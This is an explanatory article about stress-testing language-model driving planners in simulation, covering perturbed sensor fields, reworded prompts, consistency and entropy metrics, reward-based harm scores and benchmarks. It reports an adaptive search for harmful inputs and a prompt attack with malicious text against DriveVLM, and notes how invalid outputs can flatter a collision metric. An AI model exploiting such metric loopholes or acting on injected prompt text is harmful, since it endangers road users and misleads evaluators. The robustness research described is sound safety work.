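# How sensor noise and reworded prompts lead language-model driving planners to unsafe actions

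## How a language model drives a simulated car, and how its input can go wrong

Software that drives a car usually splits the work into stages. Perception software turns camera, radar or lidar signals into a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. A planner uses that list to choose what the car does next, such as braking or changing lanes, and a controller converts the choice into steering and throttle. Engineers have mostly written planners as sets of rules or trained them on large amounts of driving data. Since 2023, some research groups have instead used a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as the planner. The LLM receives a written description of the traffic and answers with an action.

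The appeal of using a language model to drive is its common sense. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a truck that is about to lose its load. A human driver keeps well back even without having met the situation before, whereas a system that learns from driving records needs many similar cases first. A language model's training text includes plenty about trucks and falling objects, so the model may not need those records.

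The text is the model's only input. When a sensor fails, the description becomes wrong or incomplete, and even correct facts can be ordered and worded in many ways. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2025) deliberately made such changes in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* and recorded how four language models responded.

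### The decision loop

Their main test bed is highway-env, a simulator of multi-lane roads that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. The car under the planner's control is the ego vehicle; the simulator drives the rest. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The simulator holds the true traffic state. For each car, that means a position (two coordinates in metres), a speed, an acceleration and lane details, namely which lane the car occupies and how far along it the car has come. The study keeps the ego vehicle and the five cars nearest to it.
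2. A filter turns the state into an observation. Four on/off switches, one for each of those four fields, show or hide the field for every car, and the filter can also add random noise to the numbers. In symbols, *o* = *Z*(*s*, *d*, *ε*), where *s* is the state, *d* the four switches and *ε* the noise.
3. A prompt generator writes the observation out in English. It adds instructions on the answer format, a preferred driving style, a list of available actions and, optionally, three few-shot examples: past scenes with their correct decisions, for the model to imitate. In symbols, *x* = *G*(*o*, *b*), where *b* collects all the choices about presentation.
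4. The language model returns text, normally some reasoning followed by the number of an action.
5. A short script extracts the number. If it finds no valid one, it sends the prompt and the answer back to the model and asks for the number alone.
6. The simulator carries out the action and moves every car forward, and the loop starts again from the new state.

The planner drives in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the input it receives next, so one bad choice can lead to another. A run ends after a fixed number of steps or at a crash.

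The Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a page of the simulator's documentation, lists five actions, numbered from 0 to 4: change to the left lane, idle (keep lane and speed), change to the right lane, go faster, and go slower. These coarse actions only reset a target lane or a target speed. Conventional controllers do the steering and throttle, so the language model never has to hold the car in its lane. The simulator treats an unavailable action, such as a lane change off the edge of the road, as "idle", which is often harmless but can cause a collision when there is a slower car ahead.

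Sensor problems enter this loop at the second step, and changes in wording enter at the third. The model can't observe either one. In the altered descriptions that Chakraborty and colleagues print, a missing speed is left out with no note such as "speed unavailable", so the model gets no sign of the fault, whereas a human driver can see that a speedometer has died.

### DiLu, and what "black-box" rules out

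The prompt format and the few-shot examples come from DiLu, which Wen and colleagues built around GPT-3.5. DiLu keeps a memory of past scenes, each with the reasoning that led to the right decision. Before every decision, it converts the description of the current scene into a vector (a list of numbers used to compare texts), finds the most similar stored scenes and pastes them into the prompt. After a drive without a collision, it saves a few key moments as new examples. After a crash, GPT-4 looks for the mistake and writes a corrected decision, which DiLu also saves.

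The examples mattered a great deal. A run succeeded if the car drove for 30 seconds without a collision, with the model making one decision per second. Without examples, GPT-3.5 never succeeded, and its median run lasted fewer than five decisions. With 40 scenes in memory and five in each prompt, it succeeded in almost every test. In a separate comparison, DiLu succeeded 70 per cent of the time on a four-lane road and 35 per cent of the time on a busier five-lane road. A conventional learning system succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the four-lane road after 600,000 training episodes.

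Two features of that set-up limit how far its results apply to real roads. DiLu took its numbers directly from the simulator, so its sensors were in effect perfect. The simulator also paused for the 5 to 10 seconds that each decision took, in which time a car at 25 metres per second would cover 125 to 250 metres. Wen and colleagues list the delay as a limitation, along with the hallucinations that their method did not remove.

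Chakraborty and colleagues reuse the prompt, add the filter, and treat the language model as a black box, meaning that a tester can see its outputs but not its weights, internal states or token probabilities (the likelihoods that the model assigns to each possible next word fragment). The tester therefore cannot compute which words in the prompt most influence the answer, train a detector on the model's internal states, or read the model's confidence from its probabilities, and can only look for problems by sending prompts and comparing the answers.

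The researchers chose to work from text alone, although all four models (DeepSeek-R1 14B, Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3.0 8B, where the last figure is the number of parameters in billions) are open and ran on the researchers' own hardware. The same tests would therefore also work on a commercial model behind a paid interface. Working from text alone also means sending a prompt more than once, because all four models ran at a temperature of 0.7 in the driving trials. This setting leaves some randomness in each reply, so even an unchanged prompt can yield different actions.

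### One frame, worked through

Chakraborty and colleagues print the full prompt and Llama's reply for one moment of driving. The ego vehicle is in the third of four lanes, 575.00 m along the road, at 24.78 m/s (about 89 km/h). The car ahead in the same lane is at 584.70 m and 19.48 m/s. The distance between them is 9.70 m and shrinks by 5.30 m every second, so it would reach zero in about 1.8 seconds if neither car changed speed.

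The real margin is about half that, because the distance is measured between a point on each car, not between their bumpers. The Farama Foundation's *Kinematics* page gives every car a default length of 5.0 m. The steering calculation in its *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* uses half the car's length, which suggests the point is at the middle, but any point gives the same gap if it is the same on both cars. Subtracting 5.00 m from 9.70 m leaves 4.70 m of free road, which closes in 0.89 seconds at 5.30 m/s. DiLu makes one decision per second, so the gap would close before the planner could make another.

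The same arithmetic works for the other cars.

| Car | Where it is | Distance from ego vehicle | Speed | Bumper gap | Time to contact at constant speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 584 | same lane, ahead | 9.70 m | 19.48 m/s | 4.70 m | 0.89 s |
| 696 | left lane, ahead | 7.64 m | 17.58 m/s | 2.64 m | 0.37 s after a change to that lane |
| 32 | right lane, ahead | 23.00 m | 16.78 m/s | 18.00 m | 2.25 s after a change to that lane |
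| 904 | right lane, behind | 15.81 m | 14.82 m/s | 10.81 m | none: it is falling back |
| 504 | same lane, behind | 42.17 m | 18.45 m/s | 37.17 m | none: it is falling back |

So accelerating, idling and moving left all lead quickly to a collision. Slowing down is the obvious choice because braking at about 3 m/s² is enough to avoid contact if the car ahead holds its speed. Moving right might also work if the ego vehicle clears the car in front before closing the last 4.70 m between them.

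Llama's reply gets the subtraction right. It gives the distance as 9.70 m and the speed difference as 5.30 m/s, and then states that "this distance is safe". By the simulator's own standard it is nowhere near safe. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* contains a driver model, a formula that sets how hard a simulated car brakes behind another one. The distance it aims for is

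*d*\* = *d*₀ + *vτ* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*)),

where *d*₀ is the spacing in stationary traffic (10.0 m from point to point, or 5.0 m plus a car length), *v* the follower's speed, *τ* a time gap of 1.5 s, Δ*v* the closing speed, and *a* and *b* the comfortable acceleration and braking rates, 3 and 5 m/s². For this frame the sum is 10.0 + 37.2 + 17.0, or about 64 m. The ego vehicle has 9.70 m, less than the formula would keep in a traffic jam, and the driver model in its place would brake as hard as its limits allow.

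A few lines later, Llama's reply describes the same 9.70 m as too short compared with a preferred following distance of 30 m and ends with "Deceleration", so the false statement did not lead to an unsafe action.

The sentence probably came from the examples. The few-shot example that the researchers print contains it word for word, but describes a scene in which the car ahead is 25.07 m away and only 2.17 m/s slower. Contact in that scene is more than nine seconds away, so calling the distance safe is defensible. The figure of 30 m also appears in that example and nowhere else in the printed prompt. If Llama's prompt included this example, or another with the same stock phrases, then the model copied both a sentence that was no longer true and the rule that kept the decision from being wrong. One frame from one small model proves little about language models in general, but it does show why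 a fluent chain of reasoning is poor evidence that the reasoning produced the action.

### What counts as a hallucination

In most writing on language models, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as unfaithful information without full grounding.

 By that standard Llama's "safe" is a hallucination, whatever the car did next.

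Planners need a different test for hallucination because their outputs are actions. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell proposed one in a 2025 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, and Chakraborty and colleagues adopt it. A planner hallucinates when its output breaks a hard constraint (an action that the robot cannot carry out), departs from the desired behaviour (a collision with another car) or has nothing to do with the task. Llama's decision to slow down does none of these. The driving tests extract the action and score only that, although a false sentence arguably also departs from desired behaviour. A planner can therefore pass even if it describes the road incorrectly, and it can still cause a collision after describing the road correctly.

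Under this definition, the study looks for two failures: wavering, where the planner chooses different actions for the same situation on different tries, and consistently choosing an action that leads to a crash. These need separate tests. In the example frame, a planner asked five times could answer "accelerate" every time and wreck the car. If it answered "decelerate" three times and "change right" twice, it would look unreliable, although either action might avoid the collision. Calling all wavering a hallucination therefore seems a little too broad. Wavering is still a warning sign, because an engineer cannot predict what such a planner will do, and in this frame a planner that wavers between "decelerate" and "idle" risks a crash.

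### Two kinds of change to the input

A perturbation is a controlled change to the planner's input. Chakraborty and colleagues group theirs into changes to the content of the observation, which imitate faulty or missing sensors, and changes to how the prompt presents the observation.

Problems like those in the first group occur in real cars. Bad light or weather causes false detections, messages on a car's internal network go missing, and one vehicle may lack a camera or lidar that another has. The study imitates these problems by removing whole fields (all positions, all speeds, all accelerations or all lane details) and by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each number. These changes cover only some of the faults that occur on a road, because each change applies to every car at once. No test hides a single car or adds one that isn't there, and a missed vehicle is surely among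 the worst errors perception software can make.

Noise of this size should rarely change a decision. In the noisy version of the example frame, the distance to the car ahead is 9.51 m based on the position field and 10.02 m based on the lane field, though the two agreed before noise was added. Both distances are far too short, so slowing down is still right. Noise affects accelerations more. Car 32 is accelerating at 0.15 m/s², and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 will make it appear to be braking more than a fifth of the time, but a sound decision here does not depend on car 32's acceleration.

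The effect of missing fields is harder to judge because the fields overlap. Removing the lane field deletes the statement that car 584 is "on the same lane as you" and the mention of four lanes. But the position field still gives both cars a sideways coordinate of 8.00, and lanes are 4 m wide by default according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.lane*, so a planner could work out which lane they are in. The lane field likewise includes each car's distance along the road, which makes up for most of a missing position field. Removing one of the two fields therefore mostly makes the planner's job harder, while removing both leaves it without any distances.

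The second group covers the order in which the prompt lists the cars and their details, the driving style, and whether the prompt includes examples. The researchers describe these as prompts of similar meaning in different phrasing. That description is accurate for the order of details, because reordering them doesn't change the facts. It therefore shouldn't change the planner's action, apart from the randomness the planner would show on an unchanged prompt.

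Changing the driving style changes the instruction itself. The conservative version tells the model to drive safely and avoid collisions. The aggressive version also puts avoiding collisions first, but asks for speed when it is safe, so a planner that follows it should accelerate more often on an open road. In the example frame, though, both styles require the same behavior, since neither permits hitting the car ahead. Examples also change the prompt's content, because they include information such as the 30 m following distance. DiLu's results without examples suggest that much of the model's driving skill comes from them.

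Missing speeds are the clearest case of lost input that may justify a different decision. Each prompt describes a single moment, so a planner without speeds cannot work them out from how far the cars have moved. In the few-shot example, the car ahead is 25.07 m away. At the speeds given, contact is more than nine seconds away, but it would be less than a second away if the car ahead were standing still. Without speeds, the descriptions of these two situations can be identical, so the planner has to give both the same answer or pick at random. Slowing down is the cautious answer, even where full information would have favoured holding speed. A test that only counts changed actions would record that caution as an inconsistency.

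## How an unreliable or unsafe decision is measured

The simplest measure of a planner's reliability is the inconsistency rate. A tester takes a set of recorded frames, asks the model for an action with the original prompt, asks again with an altered one, and works out how often the two actions differ:

*I* = (frames on which the altered prompt yields a different action) / (all frames).

This is a replay test. The frames are fixed in advance, so the model's choice has no effect on what comes next.

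In an invented example, a tester removes every speed from ten frames. The planner's action stays the same on seven frames. On two others it changes from "idle" to "decelerate", the cautious choice when speeds are missing, and on the last it changes from "decelerate" to "accelerate" behind a slow car. The inconsistency rate, the share of frames on which the action changes, is 30 per cent, although only one of the three changes is dangerous. A planner that accelerates into the car ahead on all ten frames, with or without speeds, has a rate of zero. The original answer is the reference even when it is wrong, so correcting a mistake also raises the rate.

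Chakraborty and colleagues accept that some inconsistency is expected. They want engineers to know where it occurs, so that a safer controller can take over there or developers can collect more training data. The rate is useful for that purpose, but it is not a count of errors.

Randomness in the model's replies also makes the rate of changed decisions harder to interpret. If a planner answers "decelerate" 80 per cent of the time on some frame and "idle" the other 20 per cent, two answers to the same prompt will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. If an alteration reverses these proportions, the rate rises only to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. A rate of 32 per cent on frames like this one would therefore be no evidence that the alteration had any effect. The fair baseline is the rate at which two runs of the original prompt differ.

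### How widely repeated answers spread

A tester can also measure the randomness directly by sending the same kind of prompt several times and checking how widely the answers spread across the available actions. Chakraborty and colleagues take five answers and use two formulas, in which *p*ₐ is the share of answers that name action *a*. If the answers are {1,1,1,2,2}, for instance, the share is 0.6 for "idle" (action 1) and 0.4 for "change right" (action 2).

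Normalized Shannon entropy, also called action entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₐ ln *p*ₐ / ln 5,

where an action that never appears adds nothing. Dividing by ln 5 = 1.609 puts the result on a scale from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all five equally often). For {1,1,1,2,2} the sum is 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673, so *H* = 0.42. For {1,4,4,4,4} it is 0.322 + 0.179 = 0.500, so *H* = 0.31.

The other formula, which the researchers call action diversity, is a product over the five actions:

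*D* = Π (1 − *p*ₐ) / 0.8⁵.

Each action contributes a factor of 1 minus its share of the answers, so an action that never appears contributes 1, and an action that accounts for every answer contributes 0 and makes the whole product 0. The product is largest, at 0.8⁵ = 0.328, when each of the five actions has a share of 0.2. Entropy has a minus sign because the logarithm of a share is negative, but the scale factor here has to be positive. A negative one would make every diversity score negative, and the paper's example values run from 0 to 1. For {1,1,1,2,2}, *D* = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.328 = 0.73. For {1,4,4,4,4}, *D* = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.328 = 0.49.

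| How five answers split | Example | Diversity *D* | Entropy *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | {0,0,0,0,0} | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | {1,4,4,4,4} | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 3–2 | {1,1,1,2,2} | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3–1–1 | {2,3,3,3,4} | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 2–2–1 | {2,3,3,4,4} | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 2–1–1–1 | {1,1,2,3,4} | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | {0,1,2,3,4} | 1 | 1 |

(The paper cuts off its decimals instead of rounding, so it prints 0.48 and 0.41 where the table has 0.49 and 0.42.)

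These seven patterns are the only ways five answers can split over five actions. Both formulas rank them in the same order but space them differently. Going from a 4–1 split to a 3–2 split adds 0.24 to diversity but only 0.11 to entropy, whereas going from 3–2 to 3–1–1 adds 0.05 to diversity and 0.17 to entropy. Diversity is therefore high once a planner's answers split almost evenly between two actions, while entropy rises more steadily as further actions appear.

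Diversity and entropy space their scores differently, so their averages can rank planners in opposite orders. Suppose planner A splits 3–2 on each of two frames, while planner B is unanimous on one frame and gives five different answers on the other. A looks less reliable by average diversity (0.73 against B's 0.50), but B looks less reliable by average entropy (0.50 against A's 0.42). With ten answers per frame, the two measures can rank splits differently even without averaging. A 5–5 split has higher diversity than a 7–1–1–1 split (0.76 against 0.67) but lower entropy (0.43 against 0.58).

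Five answers are also a small sample. A planner that brakes with a probability of 90 per cent gives five identical answers about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and then scores 0 on both measures. If it accelerates in the other 10 per cent of cases, those scores fail to reflect a serious risk.

For some purposes, the researchers instead count the different actions among five answers and call a moment uncertain if there are three or more. This cut-off falls between the 3–2 and 3–1–1 rows of the table, so three answers of "accelerate" and two of "decelerate" don't count as uncertain, even though this is among the most important disagreements planners could have.

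They also calculate entropy over answers pooled from many different prompts about the same frame. If a planner always accelerates when the prompt includes examples and always decelerates when it doesn't, each prompt alone has an entropy of 0, but the pooled answers split evenly. Pooled entropy therefore rises both when answers to the same prompt vary and when a consistent decision changes with the prompt. To isolate the second effect, the researchers calculate the entropy of the majority actions from only those prompts with fewer than three different answers. Their pooled values reach 2.09, so they are evidently in bits, with a maximum of log₂ 5 = 2.32, rather than on the scale from 0 to 1.

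### Uncertainty and danger

None of these formulas uses any information about the road. Diversity and entropy are both 0 whenever all five answers are the same, whether that answer would cause a collision or avoid one. The table below shows the scores for five sets of answers to the frame from the previous section, in which only braking, and perhaps moving right, avoids a collision.

| Five answers in that frame | Diversity | Entropy | Answers that lead to a collision |
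|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate × 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| decelerate × 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| idle × 1, decelerate × 4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1 |
| decelerate × 3, change right × 2 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0 if the lane change clears the car ahead |
| idle × 3, accelerate × 2 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same scores, although one planner may be safe and the other hits the car ahead whichever answer it gives.

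Chakraborty and colleagues measure danger separately, with the simulator's reward, the number that the simulator hands out after each action to say how good the result was. Their harm measure is the average reward for the sampled answers with its sign reversed:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ *R*(*s*, *a*),

where *N* is the number of answers, *s* the traffic state and *R* the reward for one step. They also use this number as a guide for search. The general formula in highway-env's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, is

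*R* = *α* (*v* − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min) − *β* · collision,

where *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, the collision term is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and *α* and *β* are weights. On the highway task, highway-env by default rewards speed linearly between 20 and 30 m/s, gives −1 for a collision, and adds a bonus for driving on the right. It then rescales the total to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the order of any two actions unchanged.

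This formula combines progress and safety into one number, so a slow car and a dangerous car can get the same score. In an example with illustrative weights *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 1 and no bonus for the right lane, "decelerate" leaves the car at 20 m/s and "accelerate" leaves it at 30 m/s. A planner that answers "decelerate" five times earns an average reward of 0, so *L* = 0. Another planner answers "accelerate" five times, and one of the five ends in a crash because the traffic reacts a little differently each time. Its average reward is (4 × 0.4 + 0.4 − 1) / 5 = 0.2, so *L* = −0.2, and it counts as less harmful than the planner that never crashes. With these weights, this is true as long as fewer than 40 per cent of its answers end in a collision. Highway-env also clips the speed term at 0 below 20 m/s, so a car crawling along a motorway loses no more reward than one at 20 m/s.

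The reward also covers only one step. In the example frame, a planner that idles crashes before its next decision, so it receives the penalty. If it instead moved right and cleared the car in front, it would be 2.25 seconds from the next slower car, but it would receive the right-lane bonus and no penalty for that step. The reward includes nothing for keeping a safe distance. highway-env omits this deliberately, because a learning system is expected to discover the value of distance from the risk that the car in front might brake at any time. That is sensible for training over many episodes, but it makes a single step's reward a poor measure of tailgating.

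Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the harm measure requires an estimate of the reward, which a tester may not have. A simulator can calculate one by playing each answer forward. On a real road, nobody can try five actions from the same instant, so a tester would need a model to predict the result of each. A tester can calculate entropy and diversity from the answers alone. The researchers also suggest other measures, such as how often an answer leads to failure. For safety alone, that seems easier to interpret than a reward that also counts speed.

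Total reward over a drive can favor a slower, safer car even when average reward per step favors a faster one that crashes. With the weights from the earlier example and the reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a car that drives at 30 m/s and crashes on its tenth step earns 9.3 in total, or 0.93 per step. A car that drives at 22.5 m/s for 40 steps without a crash earns 31.4, or 0.79 per step. The slower car's total is higher because each extra step adds reward. Chakraborty and colleagues found similar average rewards across models in their undisturbed drives, but the slower models, which crashed less, earned higher totals.

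The simulator's designers keep rewards above zero to avoid encouraging crashes. If ordinary driving could earn a negative reward, a learning system might learn to crash early to avoid further negative rewards.

### Scoring a whole drive

In a closed-loop test, the tester can record whether the car crashed. The collision-free rate is the share of runs without a collision. It requires no reward formula and reflects mistakes that build up over several decisions.

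The crash rate per run depends on how long the runs are. A planner with a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each decision gets through 30 decisions without a crash 74 per cent of the time, but through 300 only 5 per cent of the time. Rates from studies with different run lengths therefore can't be compared directly. Small samples also leave the rate uncertain. If a planner completes five runs without a crash, its true chance of crashing in a run could still be as high as 45 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). After ten crash-free runs the limit is 26 per cent, and after a hundred it is 3 per cent.

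Excessive caution can also raise the collision-free rate. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, therefore add a measure called "safe-and-swift". A run counts only if the car avoids a collision, finishes before the time limit and averages at least 90 per cent of the mean speed of a reference planner. In their merging task the reference planner averaged 24.2 m/s, so the threshold was 21.8 m/s. A script that always slowed down had a collision-free rate of 0.98 but failed the measure because it averaged only 21.0 m/s. The 90 per cent figure is a judgement, though, and the threshold depends on the reference planner. A run can also fail because the car was right to go slowly in heavy traffic.

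Tests in CARLA, a 3D simulator of towns and traffic, usually give the car a route and use three scores, which *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) describes. Route completion is the share of the route's distance that the car covers. The infraction score summarizes the penalties for collisions, lane violations and other offences, and a higher score means fewer penalties. The driving score combines these two scores into one number.

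The standard combination is a product, calculated for each route and then averaged. In one of the tests by Hamid and colleagues, LMDrive, a driving model that follows written navigation instructions, had an average route completion of 74.92 per cent and an average infraction score of 0.935. The product of those averages is 70.1, close to the reported driving score of 70.40. The two need not match exactly, as an invented pair of routes shows:

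| Route | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.5 | 50 |
| B | 20% | 1.0 | 20 |
| Average | 60% | 0.75 | 35 |

Multiplying the averages would give 45 instead of 35. The table also shows why a driving score should be reported with its two components, since low scores can come from problems that need quite different fixes. On route A, the car reached the end but incurred serious penalties. On route B, it incurred no penalties but stopped after a fifth of the distance, which left it few chances to break a rule.

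### Scoring a predicted path

Some driving models that work from camera images predict a path instead of choosing among five actions. The path is a list of positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds. Researchers usually test these models on recordings of human driving.

The most common measure is the L2 error, the average straight-line distance between the predicted positions and the ones that the recorded car actually reached:

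L2 = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂*ₜ − *p*ₜ‖,

where *p̂*ₜ is the predicted position at time *t*, *p*ₜ the recorded one and *T* the number of positions. If a model is off by 0.2 m after one second, 0.5 m after two and 1.1 m after three (invented figures), its L2 error is 0.6 m.

The error measures how far the predicted path is from the one a human driver took on one occasion, regardless of direction. A path that runs 0.6 m too far forward on an empty road is harmless, but one that runs 0.6 m to the side may put the car into a cyclist. If the human overtook a slow lorry and the model stays behind it, the model's safe plan gets a large error. The collision rate, which is the share of predicted paths that would run into something, corrects for some of this. However, the other cars keep to their recorded tracks whatever the model predicts, so they never brake or swerve in response. The model also never has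 to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

To compare models under bad conditions, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, built RoboDriveBench, a set of recorded drives with deliberately damaged camera images, lidar data or prompts. It comes with two further measures, mean corruption L2 (MCL2) and mean corruption collision (MCC):

MCL2 = (L2 on damaged input / L2 on clean input) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

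MCC = (collision rate on damaged input / collision rate on clean input) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

Both are percentages, and 100 per cent means the damage made no difference. An output is invalid if the test software can't extract a path from it. The ordinary averages leave out invalid outputs, so a model could improve its L2 error by giving invalid replies on the hardest frames. The factor on the right is meant to penalise this.

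The penalty for invalid replies is mild, since the factor only approaches 2 even when nearly every reply is invalid. A model that returns no usable path on half the frames and drives as usual on the rest scores 150 per cent. A model that always returns a path but has 50 per cent more collisions gets the same score, though the first is surely more dangerous.

The factor also does not reliably cancel the benefit of leaving invalid replies out of the average. In one test with malicious text in the prompt, DriveVLM, a model that reasons in words about camera images, produced 673 invalid outputs. Its collision rate on the remaining frames was 0.22 per cent, against 0.29 per cent on clean input. With about 5,900 frames in the test, the formula gives (0.22 / 0.29) × 1.11, or roughly 85 per cent (the paper's figure, presumably from unrounded rates, is 83), so by this measure the attack made DriveVLM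 safer. Liao and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that the worst frames may have dropped out of the average because they yielded no path.

Dividing by each model's own clean result can also make a less safe model look better. Suppose that model A has 1 collision per 1,000 frames on clean input and 3 on damaged input, while model B has 10 and 11 (invented numbers, with no invalid outputs). A's MCC is 300 per cent and B's is 110 per cent, so B appears far more robust. Yet A has fewer collisions on damaged input than B has on clean input. The ratio measures how much the damage changes a model's behaviour, but it is misleading as a measure of which model is safer.

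A real model can also have a lower MCC than another while colliding more often. When Liao and colleagues darkened the images, the collision rate of UniAD, a driving network without a language model, rose from 0.13 to 0.35 per cent, giving an MCC of 269 per cent. The rate of OpenEMMA, which uses a language model, fell from 0.58 to 0.55 per cent, giving an MCC of 96 per cent. UniAD still collided less often on the darkened images than OpenEMMA did on the clean ones. Liao and colleagues attribute OpenEMMA's low MCC to its already high collision rate on clean images.

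A small denominator also makes the ratio unstable. A clean collision rate of 0.13 per cent is about eight frames, so two more collisions on clean inputs would have lowered UniAD's MCC from 269 to about 213 per cent.

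## Recorded frames replayed with altered prompts

Chakraborty and colleagues altered prompts by hand before they automated the search for harmful inputs. They needed a fixed set of traffic situations, so they let a conventional planner drive on the simulated highway in five runs with different random seeds and recorded every step. This planner, Optimistic Planning of Deterministic Systems (OPD), searches through sequences of actions and explores the ones with the highest potential reward first. It uses no language model and needs no training.

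The researchers then gave each recorded frame to DeepSeek, Llama, Dolphin and Qwen. Each model first chose an action from the original description under four settings: a conservative or an aggressive driving style, each with and without few-shot examples. It then chose again from altered descriptions of the same frame, which gave the inconsistency rate.

The researchers removed sensor fields, added noise, and shuffled the order of the cars and of the details listed for each car. They also combined these changes, so one altered prompt, for example, contained only noisy positions and speeds. They did not change the few-shot examples, which kept all their fields in the usual order.

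### How often the actions changed

*Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, plots the inconsistency rates and compares them in the text. DeepSeek's action changed less often than Llama's. Qwen's rates were similar to DeepSeek's, and Dolphin's were similar to Llama's.

Neither size alone nor long reasoning explains that split. Qwen and Dolphin both have 8 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off Qwen's "thinking" mode because a single decision could otherwise take more than five minutes, as it did with DeepSeek.

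Few-shot examples lowered Llama's rate under every kind of alteration. The printed example contains a fixed procedure (check whether to accelerate, then whether to idle, then slow down) and ends in "decelerate". A model that imitates it may answer "decelerate" to many different descriptions, so Llama's lower rate is weak evidence that the examples helped it understand the road situation.

DeepSeek's action changed more often under the aggressive style than under the conservative one, probably because the conservative style gave it a default of slowing down. With unaltered prompts and the conservative style, DeepSeek drove very slowly, and a planner that slows down in nearly every situation rarely changes its action. Under the aggressive style, the action depends more on a judgement about each gap.

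The researchers say shuffling had a drastic impact on the inconsistency rate, with or without noise. They tested Qwen and Dolphin on shuffled but otherwise complete descriptions only when the prompt included examples, so the result for prompts without examples comes only from DeepSeek and Llama.

### How much of the change is chance

Some actions would have changed even if the researchers had sent the original prompt twice, but they report no such baseline for this experiment. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a study of language models in automated driving, treats this randomness as a separate problem because a vehicle needs repeatable actions.

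The later automated search gives a rough idea of how large the random part could be. The researchers collected five answers under each combination of prompt settings. Llama gave three or more different actions under about 60 per cent of the combinations, and Qwen did so under about 24 per cent. When five answers contain at least three different actions, at least 7 of the 10 pairs of answers disagree. On average, two Llama answers under the same settings would differ at least about 42 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.7), and two Qwen answers at least about 17 per cent (0.24 × 0.7).

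These figures are not a clean baseline, because the search used other frames and, in three quarters of the possible combinations, each of the five prompts had fresh noise, a fresh order or both. Still, I would not be surprised if much of Llama's inconsistency would remain without any alteration.

The missing baseline most weakens the comparison between Llama and DeepSeek, because Llama's higher rate could mean that it is more sensitive to its input or just that its answers are more random. The shuffling result is more reliable, because randomness affects every alteration of a given model's prompts to a similar degree and so cannot easily explain why shuffling stands out.

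The altered prompts also contain a wording change that the researchers probably did not intend. The original description has "The position of it is", but both altered descriptions that they print have "Its position is", so even a prompt that was only supposed to lose a field is worded slightly differently. The difference is probably harmless, but an experiment on wording should check this, for instance by putting the complete, unaltered facts into the new template.

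*GridDriver* (2026) presents a model that plans a path from sensor data and text, and tests it on recordings of real driving. The test keeps the model and the frames fixed, changes only the text, and compares the new paths with those planned with no text or with neutral text of the same length. The neutral text is a control for how far the path moves simply because some text is present.

For moving cars, generic text changed the length of the three-second path by no more than 0.14 m on average and hardly shifted it sideways. Instructions to make an impossible turn barely changed its length but caused small sideways shifts. These averages keep the sign of each change, so a path that becomes 1 m longer on one frame cancels out one that becomes 1 m shorter on another. The average can therefore be near zero even when the path changes a lot on individual frames.

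The choice of frames also limits the central study's results. OPD was the fastest driver in the study and sometimes crashed. DeepSeek's inconsistency rate therefore describes difficult situations that DeepSeek, with its conservative prompt, might rarely get into when it controls the car.

Five runs also yield few frames. In another of the study's experiments, five runs produced about 55 time steps. If the replay set was about that size, a rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true margin would be wider, because successive frames from one drive resemble each other.

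### What the noise does to one frame

Chakraborty and colleagues print a version of the example frame with the speeds removed, noise added and the order shuffled. This version gives each car's position twice, as coordinates and as a distance along the lane, and the noise affects the two separately.

| Car | True distance from ego vehicle | From noisy positions | From noisy lane details |
|---|---|---|---|
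| 584 (same lane, ahead) | 9.70 m | 9.51 m | 10.02 m |
| 696 (left lane, ahead) | 7.64 m | 7.56 m | 7.98 m |
| 32 (right lane, ahead) | 23.00 m | 22.62 m | 23.45 m |
| 904 (right lane, behind) | 15.81 m | 15.46 m | 15.51 m |
| 504 (same lane, behind) | 42.17 m | 41.93 m | 41.86 m |

Each distance is the difference between two noisy numbers, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.28 m. The disagreement between the two versions of a distance depends on four noisy numbers, so it has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √4, or 0.40 m. The 0.51 m disagreement for car 584 is therefore not unusual.

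The errors do not change the correct action. At the true closing speed, contact is 0.85 seconds away based on the positions and 0.95 seconds based on the lane details.

A separate problem is that the noisy prompt doesn't warn that its fields give contradictory distances. Conventional software could average the two distances before passing them to the planner, which here gives 9.77 m, within 7 cm of the truth. A language model might do the same, or it might use whichever number comes first. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested language models on multi-step software tasks with corrupted information and found that they often passed altered information along without recognising the alteration.

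Small errors can still change an action if the model applies a strict threshold, such as the 30 m preferred following distance in the printed example. A true gap of 30.2 m would read as less than 30 m about 24 per cent of the time, and the model might then switch from "idle" to "decelerate". This counts as an inconsistency, although either action is probably fine at that distance.

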